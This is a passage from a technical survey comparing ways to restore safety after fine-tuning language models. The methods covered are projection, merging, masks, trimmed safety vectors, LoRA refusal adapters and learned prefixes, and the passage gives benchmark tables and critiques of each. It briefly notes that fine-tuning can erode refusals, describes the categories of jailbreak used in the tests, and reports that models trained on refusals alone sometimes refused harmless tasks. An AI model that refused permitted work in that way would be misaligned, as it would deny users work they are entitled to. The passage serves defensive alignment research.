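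SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than the originals. SafeLoRA can hardly do that, because it only removes changes, whereas SafeMERGE adds new safety training. Part of SafeMERGE's lead over SafeLoRA comes from this extra data. A fairer comparison is with SafeInstruct, which mixes up to 2,500 examples from the same safety collection into the fine-tuning data. For all four models, on both GSM8K and a set of biomedical questions, SafeMERGE matched or beat SafeInstruct on task accuracy and both safety tests. The margins were often small. When Llama-3.1 was fine-tuned on GSM8K, 8.8% of its answers were unsafe with SafeMERGE and 12.5% with SafeInstruct.

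The choice of layers also seems to matter. When the team picked layers by the size of the change instead of its direction, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell to 42.1%, below even the original model's 73.8%. Merging an equal number of random layers would be a cleaner test of the similarity score. The merging rule mattered too. Drop and rescale did about as well as plain averaging, but TIES returned most of the models to roughly their original accuracy, for example lowering Qwen-2.5 from 78.4% to 56.7%.

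Like RESTA's original tests, these tests use direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The claim that general knowledge survived is also weak for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 23.6% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Shrinking the change gradually

As in the two-weight example, a hard projection can discard task learning along with the damage. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the suspect part of the change instead of deleting it. Like SafeLoRA, it needs the adapter, the aligned model and the base model.

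A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, and CSULoRA checks both sides. It finds the input and output directions that account for 95% of V's squared size and splits the adapter's change into four blocks. One block lies in V's directions on both sides, two blocks on one side only, and the last on neither. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b},\qquad \lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

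E_b, E_in and E_total are the squared sizes of the block, the unchanged block and the whole change, respectively. A small block outside V's directions shrinks very little, while a dominant one shrinks a lot. Every block keeps at least 1/21 of its size, because λ is at most 20. Finally, the method cuts the result back to the adapter's original rank, so the repaired adapter fits wherever the old one did.

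In the two-weight example, the part inside V's direction has a squared size of 3.2 and the part outside has 5. The outside part therefore shrinks to 42%, and the change becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}+0.42\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.18\\1.64\end{pmatrix}$$

The second weight now rises by 1.64, much closer to the 2 that the task needed, but 42% of the damage remains. Shrinking reduces the trade-off, though it still removes some of the learning along with the damage.

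Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench and the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attacks | IFEval | Gemma-3-4B-it, attacks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
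| Original model | 2.69% | 73.57 | 2.50% | 76.50 |
| LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96 | 48.85% | 84.42 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.12% | 80.89 | 4.04% | 85.06 |
| RESTA | 5.19% | 66.47 | 6.54% | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20 | 1.35% | 85.78 |

CSULoRA lost 3.8 of the 9.4 points that fine-tuning had gained on Llama, and none of the gain on Gemma. RESTA restored most of the safety but left both models worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning.

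Marchenko Breneur and colleagues conclude that gradual shrinking is more reliable than hard projection. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because CSULoRA corrects every adapted matrix, whereas SafeLoRA corrects only those below a threshold. They ran SafeLoRA at its default threshold of 0.5 on both models. It worked well on Gemma but not on Llama, where a higher threshold might have helped. Their safety measure also checks only for refusal phrases, so it doesn't show whether an answer without one is harmful.

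Safe Delta, which Ning Lu and colleagues published in 2025, also corrects the fine-tuning change after training. As Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how much the change has reduced safety, then applies a correction that limits that reduction while preserving utility.

### Learning which changes to keep

Nothing in V shows which changes the new task needs. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, find the harmful changes by training instead. Their method, SOMF, takes the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and a set of harmful questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. It learns a mask M with one entry for every entry of the task vector:

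$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+M\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where M is 1, the model keeps the fine-tuned weight, and where M is 0, the weight goes back to its aligned value. Training adjusts only the mask, so that safe answers become more likely relative to unsafe ones. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the method trains with values in between, adds random noise, and can round the mask values at the end. The mask keeps each weight between its aligned and fine-tuned values, so it can't overshoot the way RESTA can.

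Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which they aligned and then fine-tuned with LoRA on five tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each answer with that of the model before alignment. The score can be negative, so it appears to be the share of wins minus the share of losses. On CatQA, the average score fell from 76.2 to 37.2 after fine-tuning. RESTA raised it to 52.1, and the better of two versions of SOMF raised it to 77.1. The same version of SOMF left GSM8K accuracy at 10.5%, compared with 10.3% before the repair and 7.1% with RESTA. It lowered the HumanEval score by about one point, while RESTA did not lower it.

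The contrast was sharper in TinyLlama, a fully fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters. RESTA cut its GSM8K accuracy from 15.1% to 2.9%, while SOMF left it at 15.2%.

SOMF can also learn a single mask for several fine-tuned models as it merges them. With four averaged models, the CatQA score rose from 38.5 to 82.6, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 11.3% to 8.2%.

### Trimming the safety vector

A developer can also leave the fine-tuning change alone and trim the safety vector. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use 500 harmful questions and answers to make a reversal vector like RESTA's. They argue that a small part of this vector restores safety and a larger part suppresses other abilities, and they try to add only the part that restores safety.

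To find it, they run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model and record the outputs of each layer. Singular value decomposition then sorts the directions in those outputs by how strongly they occur. The method keeps the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U and projects the safety vector onto them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{ft}}+\alpha\,UU^\top v$$

The method can also give extra weight to the strongest of these directions. Its projection acts on the patch rather than on the fine-tuning change, as in SafeLoRA, so it can't delete any task learning directly. The patch can still interfere with the task if the two share directions. It's unclear whether the chosen directions are specific to safety. They are the ones in which a layer responds most strongly to refusals, and some may occur just as strongly in ordinary text.

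The number of directions kept varies by layer. If direction i accounts for a share p_i of the total squared size, it contributes −p_i log p_i to the layer's entropy. The method keeps directions until their contributions pass a set fraction of the total entropy. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. A threshold of 50% keeps two directions, although the first holds 70% of the squared size. The rule therefore keeps more of the weaker directions than a cut-off by size would.

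LSSF's trimmed vector evidently helps most when the full vector harms the model. After fine-tuning to sort questions by topic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 63% and refused only 4% of AdvBench prompts. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF raised refusals to 100% and kept accuracy at 64%. Trimming made much less difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a news-sorting task, both methods kept accuracy at 92%, with refusals at 99% for RESTA and 100% for LSSF.

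LSSF also worked for hardening an undamaged model. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data, which raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98% but cut its IFEval score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the low-rank part of this change gave the same refusal rate with an IFEval score of 81.9. The main measures don't cover over-refusal.

### A purer vector and a weaker dose

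Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, try to avoid the unwanted part of the vector from the start. They too use a reversal vector, but while training the unsafe copy they replace the model with a linear approximation of itself:

$$f(x;\theta')\approx f(x;\theta)+(\theta'-\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$$

In a linear approximation of the model, the output changes in exact proportion to the change in the weights, so the effects of two changes add up. The approximation holds only for small changes. Earlier work on task arithmetic found that vectors of weight changes trained this way interfere less with one another. The developer trains the safety vector once for each model architecture and reuses it for different tasks.

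To limit the safety vector, EnchTable first rescales the whole vector to a tenth of the length of the fine-tuning change. Then, in each layer i, it computes a score s_i for how much the main directions of the safety vector overlap with those of the fine-tuning change, and multiplies the safety vector in that layer by e^(−s_i). A layer with no overlap keeps its full rescaled vector, while a score of 1 reduces it to 37% and a score of 2 to 14%.

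The table shows results for three public models built on Llama-3-8B. The first figure is the average share of unsafe answers on four sets of harmful questions, and the second is the score on tests of the model's speciality. The EnchTable column shows a version that patches only the feed-forward blocks in the middle eight of the 32 layers.

| Speciality | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | EnchTable |
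|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% / 67.4 | 2.0% / 61.6 | 4.8% / 53.7 | 1.9% / 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1% / 59.7 | 4.2% / 44.3 | 57.6% / 3.0 | 0.6% / 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3% / 73.7 | 23.3% / 61.7 | 4.8% / 56.9 | 0.2% / 73.8 |

EnchTable was the safest of these methods in code, mathematics and medicine. It lost three points in code and almost nothing in the other two fields. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vendor's aligned model, gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the questions.

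SafeLoRA may have collapsed in mathematics because it pulled the models back towards the weights they had before fine-tuning, as one would expect if it erases the change in the matrices it projects. Two general merging rules in the same comparison, Model Breadcrumbs and Model Stock, may have done the same, since their scores were nearly the same as SafeLoRA's in all three fields. SafeLoRA did well when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for code with LoRA. It cut unsafe answers from 27.3% to 2.7% and lost 1.5 points of the code score, while EnchTable cut them to 5.1% and lost 0.6 points.

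On other architectures, EnchTable patched only the attention blocks. Unsafe answers fell from 32.4% to 5.4% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 64.8% to 15.0% in OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, and both models' code scores rose slightly. RESTA made the Qwen model almost as safe as EnchTable did but had no effect on the Mistral model.

Wu and colleagues also tested the code model with each part of the method removed in turn. Without rescaling, the linearised vector left the code score unchanged and unsafe answers at about 80%. The raw vector must have been too small to matter, so the rescaling, which the team presents as a way to limit interference, seems to have strengthened the vector here. With rescaling but ordinary training, unsafe answers stayed at 63.7%. RESTA also uses ordinary training but reached 2.0% on the same model, so linear training may not be essential. The ordinary vector may have needed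 a different length.

EnchTable also resisted jailbreaks better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It gave unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of requests that used role play, slang or misspellings, compared with 30 to 60% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Requests with a false stated purpose still succeeded 25 to 45% of the time in code and mathematics. None of the eleven test sets measures over-refusal.

### What each method needs

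| Method | Safety data | Reference weights | Work for each fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | None | Aligned and base | Choose a threshold |
| CSULoRA | None | Aligned and base | None, as the settings are fixed |
| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers | Aligned and base | Choose a threshold and a merging weight |
| SOMF | Harmful questions with a safe and an unsafe answer | Aligned | Train a mask |
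| LSSF | 500 harmful answers and 128 refusals | Aligned | Choose an entropy threshold and a coefficient |
| EnchTable | Harmful answers from BeaverTails | Aligned, and the model before fine-tuning | Rescale the vector, with default settings |

If a developer hasn't published the base model, an unsafe copy of the aligned model can be used instead. Hsu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on Llama-2. But making the copy requires harmful data, so SafeLoRA and CSULoRA lose the advantage of not needing any. LSSF and EnchTable always require an unsafe copy.

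Thresholds need more careful tuning than the papers suggest. SafeLoRA worked with a threshold of 0.35 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues that value changed almost nothing, and 0.5 repaired Gemma but not Llama. Seth and colleagues point out that research teams typically test a new repair on their own damaged models, with their own judge and versions of competing methods. A competing method's poor result may therefore come from a bad setting, so developers should try several thresholds before rejecting it.

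## Low-rank refusal adapters and learned prefixes

SafePatching and LSSF train a large patch and then trim it, whereas a LoRA adapter is small from the start because it can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this limit is enough to protect a model's other abilities.

### Adapters trained only on refusals

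The team first trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of safety data and ordinary instructions. The mixtures that made the models safest also damaged their general abilities the most. Changing the source or amount of ordinary data improved one only by worsening the other.

They then trained LoRA adapters only on safety data, which paired about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types with safe answers written by GPT-4. The table compares the adapters with full training on the same data ("full, safety") and on that data plus 12,000 ordinary instructions ("full, mixed"). The WildJailbreak column gives attack success rates in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems.

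| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| | Full, safety | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| | Full, mixed | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| | LoRA, safety | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| | Full, safety | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
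| | Full, mixed | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| | LoRA, safety | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| | Full, safety | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| | Full, mixed | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| | LoRA, safety | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

The adapter worked best on Llama, where it cut the attack success rate from 18.30% to 0.45% and lowered the MMLU score by only one point. Full training on the same data stopped slightly more attacks but cut the MMLU score to 9.34. Adding ordinary instructions prevented that drop but left the attack success rate at 15.30%.

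The results on Mistral were weaker. About 7% of attacks still succeeded, and the model lost 3.5 points on MMLU and 0.35 on MT-Bench. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a rank-16 adapter cut the attack success rate from 29.55% to 6.10% but lowered MMLU by 2.2 points and MATH-500 by 3.8. Both losses were larger than on the 7B model from the same family.

Mou and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. LoRA adapters trained with DPO preserved general ability at least as well in most tests, but attacks still succeeded 29.40% of the time on Qwen-7B, 11.15% on Llama and 40.00% on Mistral.

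In most layers, the adapters changed the weights more than full training did, partly because their learning rate was ten times as high. Mou and colleagues propose that the adapters still did less harm because their changes lie in directions that the backbone hardly uses. Adapters of the same form for finance and code lowered Llama's general scores more than the safety adapter did.

These results seem to contradict those of Ham and colleagues, whose model refused everything after training on refusals alone. Mou and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so it's unclear whether the results really conflict. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but their paper gives no refusal rate for those.

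### Why some MMLU scores collapsed

MMLU scores of 6 and 9 are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so lost knowledge alone can't explain them. Mou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it begins with the right letter. A refusal counts as wrong, and so does a correct answer that opens with an explanation. They read the fully trained models' answers and found that the models often refused harmless instructions.

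Clearer evidence comes from full DPO training on safety data, which cut Llama's MMLU score to 11.83 but left its MATH-500 score unchanged at 45.8 and its MT-Bench score at 7.37. A model that had lost most of its knowledge could hardly do so well on those tests. If Llama still knew as much, its lower MMLU score would mean that it answered in the required form only about a fifth as often as before.

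Answer format probably explains some of the change too. Mou and colleagues show a multiple-choice question that the DPO model answered wrongly and in the wrong format. Full training with ordinary instructions also raised Llama's MMLU score nine points above the untreated model's, probably because it taught the model to answer in the expected format.

Mistral may still have lost some general ability. After full training on safety data, it solved only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and scored 3.08 on MT-Bench. Without separate counts of refusals and wrong answers, a reader can't tell how much the model had forgotten.

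### Three rounds of patching

Mou and colleagues also tested repeated patching, as Zhao and colleagues had done with SafePatching. They split the 15 jailbreak types into three groups, trained on one group at a time, and compared LoRA refusal training with full DPO training, again on safety data alone. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak in per cent, followed by the change in MMLU score over all three rounds.

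| Model | Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 | 70.43 → 69.83 |
| | Full DPO | 40.05 | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 | 70.43 → 69.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 | 54.48 → 53.70 |
| | Full DPO | 18.30 | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 | 54.48 → 44.65 |

The LoRA models ended up safer in both cases. Full DPO training lowered Llama's MMLU score by ten points, mostly in the last round, but caused no comparable drop for Qwen. Because the comparison changes both the form of the patch and the training method, it can't show how much of the advantage comes from LoRA.

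Patching in rounds worked less well than training on all 15 types together, which left attack success rates of 7.80% on Qwen and 0.45% on Llama. Llama's MT-Bench score also fell in every round, from 7.43 to 7.39, 7.22 and 7.16. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers would adapt to each patch.

### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability badly. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave the cost its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance J that safety training causes, or zero if performance doesn't drop:

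$$\text{tax}=\max\bigl(0,\;J(\theta_{\text{before}})-J(\theta_{\text{after}})\bigr)$$

Huang and colleagues measured how much safety training reduced the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen instruction-tuned model. They updated all its weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three benchmarks: AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which contain competition mathematics, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails.

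| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal and SafeChain are two safety datasets. Every DirectRefusal example has the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Training a 32B reasoning model on DirectRefusal made it safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain's examples have long chains of thought. Training on them harmed the model's reasoning less but left nearly a third of its answers harmful. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score by eight points without making the model any safer.

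Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the safety tax to a mismatch between the safety data and the model's own way of writing. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Full training on the original data cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, but the rewritten data cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety rate was 96.3% with the rewritten data and 99.5% with the original.

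The choice of data therefore explains much of the loss in general ability, even when training can change every weight. The exact figures are less certain because Xie and colleagues limited each response, including its reasoning, to 5,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the form of the patch. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on one or a few directions, but they noticed that full training changes a model in far more. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the weight change from full safety training had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank measures how many directions a weight change has, but counts weak ones less.

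The two researchers therefore trained adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, for this model and two others, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The adapters changed only the feed-forward blocks. On direct harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, the models became about as safe as after full training. Their accuracy on mathematics, science and code stayed close to the original models' accuracy. It dropped slightly for the 14B model on code and the 8B model on AIME, and rose for the 7B model.

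The comparison may slightly favour LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a checkpoint after each pass through the training data, ten for LoRA and five for full training, and used the test sets to choose the best checkpoint for each method. They also excluded jailbreaks, arguing that these require other defences.

Part of the loss in coding performance was over-refusal, as with MMLU. The fully trained models often refused to write code. The standard coding test didn't reveal this because it supplied the first words of each answer, which led the models to write a program. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed those words, so that refusals counted as failures.

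They then varied the adapter on the 14B model to find the smallest one that worked:

- Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and accuracy on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- Adding adapters to the attention blocks brought no clear gain.
- Each feed-forward block has an up-projection, which widens the data, a gate, which controls how much of the widened data passes, and a down-projection, which narrows it again. Adapting only the up-projection did about as well as adapting all three, and better on code. Adapting only the gate or the down-projection did worse.
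- With adapters in only 16 of the 48 layers, layers 17 to 32 gave better results than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. They matched a patch on all layers for AIME and GPQA and came close for code.

Zhao and colleagues' plots for Llama-2-7B-Chat also show most of the safety patch's important entries in the middle layers and the feed-forward blocks. The experiment on the 14B model is better evidence because it changed each part separately and measured the effect.

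### A theorem about surplus rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a theorem about when LoRA preserves an old skill. It applies to a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs, a much simpler system than a language model. The matrix Θ_old gives the correct outputs for the old task, and Θ_new gives those for the new task. Training starts at Θ_old and uses only data from the new task.

The result depends on how many directions the old skill occupies. A matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Its intrinsic dimension, another name for the stable rank, is

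$$\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10, while a single dominant one gives a value close to 1. Let r be the adapter's rank and r_new the rank of Θ_new. If r is at least r_new, the loss on the old task after training satisfies

$$L_{\text{old}}\le C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{old}})}+o(1)$$

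C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, so it represents complete failure. The o(1) term is negligible when the noise in the data is small enough. The damage therefore grows with the surplus rank and shrinks as the old skill spreads over more directions.

The damage comes from noise in the new task's inputs. Some of this noise lies in the old task's directions, where the old weights turn it into unwanted output. Training can lower the new task's loss slightly by erasing those weights. Full training erases all of them, and the old loss rises to at least C. With LoRA, most of the adapter's rank is used to learn the new task. Only the remaining rank can erase old weights, and it removes the strongest directions first.

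If the old matrix has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 12 and the largest square is 9, so the intrinsic dimension is 12/9, or about 1.33. One surplus rank then erases the strongest direction and raises the old loss to 75% of C. If the old matrix had ten equal singular values, one surplus rank would raise the loss to only 10% of C.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simulations show the same pattern. The new task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2. When the old task's dimension was also 1.2, no rank gave a low loss on both tasks. When it was 15.5, a narrow range of ranks did, and when it was 118.5, a wide range did.

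The rank can also be too low. A second theorem shows that the loss on the new task is at least C(1 − r/intdim(Θ_new)). If refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 5, a rank-1 adapter would have a loss of at least 0.8C.

The bound on the old loss requires several assumptions:

- The two tasks' signals lie in perpendicular directions of the input.
- Each task has some noise, but far less than the other task's signal.
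- The largest singular value of Θ_old, divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of Θ_new, is less than the new task's ratio of signal to noise. This makes learning the new task worth more than erasing the old one.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss. In practice, developers usually stop after a few passes.

The theorem can explain how a model forgets mathematics, but not over-refusal, such as refusing a harmless question that contains an alarming word. It assumes that harmful and harmless prompts lie in perpendicular directions, in which case learning to refuse the harmful ones would hardly affect the others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also do not measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning in a language model. They infer from the complexity of reasoning that this dimension is high.

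Experiments on the adapter's rank give the theorem mixed support. The theorem implies that excess rank harms the old skill, but Mou and colleagues found slightly more harm at very low ranks, and weaker safety at very high ones. This may be due to how standard LoRA scales the product BA, which it multiplies by α/r. Both teams used α = 16, so the multiplier is 16 at rank 1 but only 1 at rank 16, and lowering the rank also makes training more aggressive. Experiments that change the rank but not α therefore can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of scaling.

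### Why the two studies disagree

If the theorem carries over to language models, LoRA should fail when the skill to be preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but isn't a reasoning model. They found no good balance of safety and utility with LoRA, and they attribute this to the low intrinsic dimension of instruction following. But LoRA worked on Mou and colleagues' models, which are also instruction-tuned.

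| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | Qwen2, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B; Llama-3.1, 8B; Mistral, 7B |
| Result with LoRA | No good balance of safety and utility | 79 to 98% fewer successful attacks on WildJailbreak, with small losses in most tests |
| Safety data | Plain harmful requests with short refusals | Jailbreak prompts with safe answers from GPT-4 |
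| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Safety tests | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, SG-Bench, SALAD-Bench |
| Utility tests | COPA, MultiRC, CB | MT-Bench, MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval |

Model size could explain the difference, since a small model may have less capacity for a new behaviour. But in Mou and colleagues' tests, the 14B model lost more than the 7B model from the same family, so tolerance doesn't always increase with size. Neither team tested an instruction-tuned model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

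The utility tests are a less likely explanation. COPA, MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CB (whether a text commits its speaker to a claim) all require short answers, so a model that refuses too much would score badly. But that is also true of MMLU as Mou and colleagues score it, and their adapters lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.5 points.

The training differs a great deal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate five times as high, and their main experiments also used ten passes over the data and a rank of 1, which comes with a large multiplier. Their data may also matter. Jailbreak prompts are often long and oddly worded, so an adapter could learn to recognise them by style. Plain harmful questions look much more like harmless ones, so refusals can spread to harmless questions more easily.

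Training is probably the main cause, but it can't be the only one, because a similar recipe did little harm to the larger reasoning models. The model's small size may have made the harm worse.

A better experiment would use instruction-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters from one family, and reasoning models of the same sizes. Researchers would train each model with both recipes, keep α/r constant, run the same tests on each and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the losses appeared with only one recipe, the training would be the cause. If they appeared only in the 1.5B models of both kinds, the cause would be size. The theory about intrinsic dimension would gain real support if losses appeared in the instruction-tuned models at every size and in none of the reasoning models.

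### A learned prefix

A safety patch can also stay outside the weights. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "safety policy patching", which uses a learned prefix. A language model turns each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers. The prefix consists of 50 extra embeddings that the operator puts in front of the user's prompt. These embeddings needn't match any real words, and training adjusts only their numbers. For Llama-2-7B, where each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the prefix has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, or 0.003% of the model.

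The training data comes from a safer model, the teacher. The developer starts the prefix from the embeddings of a written instruction, such as one to generate safe responses, and trains it to make the backbone imitate the teacher's answers. DPO then teaches it to prefer the teacher's answer y⁺ to the backbone's own answer y⁻:

$$L(P)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta d}\right),\qquad d=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid P,x)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid P,x)}{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

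P is the prefix, and d measures how much more the prefix favours the safe answer than the unsafe one. Both steps are necessary. In the tests, imitation alone barely reduced toxic language, while DPO alone reduced it but made the text much less fluent. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model or come from a different model family.

The first tests measure toxic language rather than refusal. The models continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, before and after patching.

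| Backbone | Toxic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The prefix barely lowered the Llama models' MMLU scores, but Aya's fell by more than five points. In a separate breakdown by subject, Aya's score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%. A plain written instruction to generate safe responses had little effect, leaving the toxic share between 83% and 90%.

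Arif and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmless instructions, which made them comply with 68 to 70% of harmful HarmBench requests. The learned prefix cut the compliance rate to zero. It also cut the success rate of three jailbreak methods from 100% to zero on every model.

But Arif and colleagues report no test of these prefixes on harmless requests, so the patched models may simply refuse everything. The data may also contain an error. For all three models, the patched model and its teacher have the same perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is) to four decimal places, which is unlikely because the published sample answers differ in wording.

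On Llama-2-7B, the prefix and a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 12 times as many parameters each reduced toxicity by 69%. A rank-16 adapter reduced it by 73%. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5%, while the adapters slowed it by more than 22%, though merging the adapters into the model's weights would avoid this delay. A prefix, like a separate adapter, is easy to remove if it proves faulty, but it is also easy to leave out.

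Prefixes for different problems combined badly. With a prefix trained against toxic language, Llama-2-7B produced a toxic continuation for 43% of prompts. Averaging that prefix with one against gender bias raised the share to 100%, the same as without any patch. This isn't surprising, because the two prefixes start from different instructions, and there is no reason for a position in one to match the same position in the other.

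Further training worked better, but the model still lost much of the earlier improvement. When Arif and colleagues trained the same prefix on gender bias after toxicity, the toxic share rose to 58%. When they froze the first prefix and trained a second one to use alongside it, the share rose to 83%. Both runs included old toxicity examples to limit forgetting. After a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, the share was 85% with the first method and 93% with the second.

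Mou and colleagues' adapters did much better over three rounds, but every round trained the same behaviour, refusal. Arif and colleagues trained a different behaviour each time, which is a harder test. LoRA adapters might forget just as much if a developer used them to fix several unrelated problems.

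## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

If refusing harmful requests depended on directions in the weights that no other ability used, a developer could add a safety patch at any strength without lowering general ability. The developer could also remove the unsafe part of a fine-tuning update and keep all of the new skill. SafeLoRA and similar projection methods rely on something close to this separation. Mou and colleagues, who trained LoRA adapters only on refusals, argue that safety has nearly separate directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five models for such directions and found none.

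### Singular vectors

Both teams use singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad Wx=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each piece takes the part of the input x that lies along an input direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along an output direction u_i. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. These directions are called singular vectors, and the leading ones are those with the largest singular values.

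Take a small matrix and a patch for it:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

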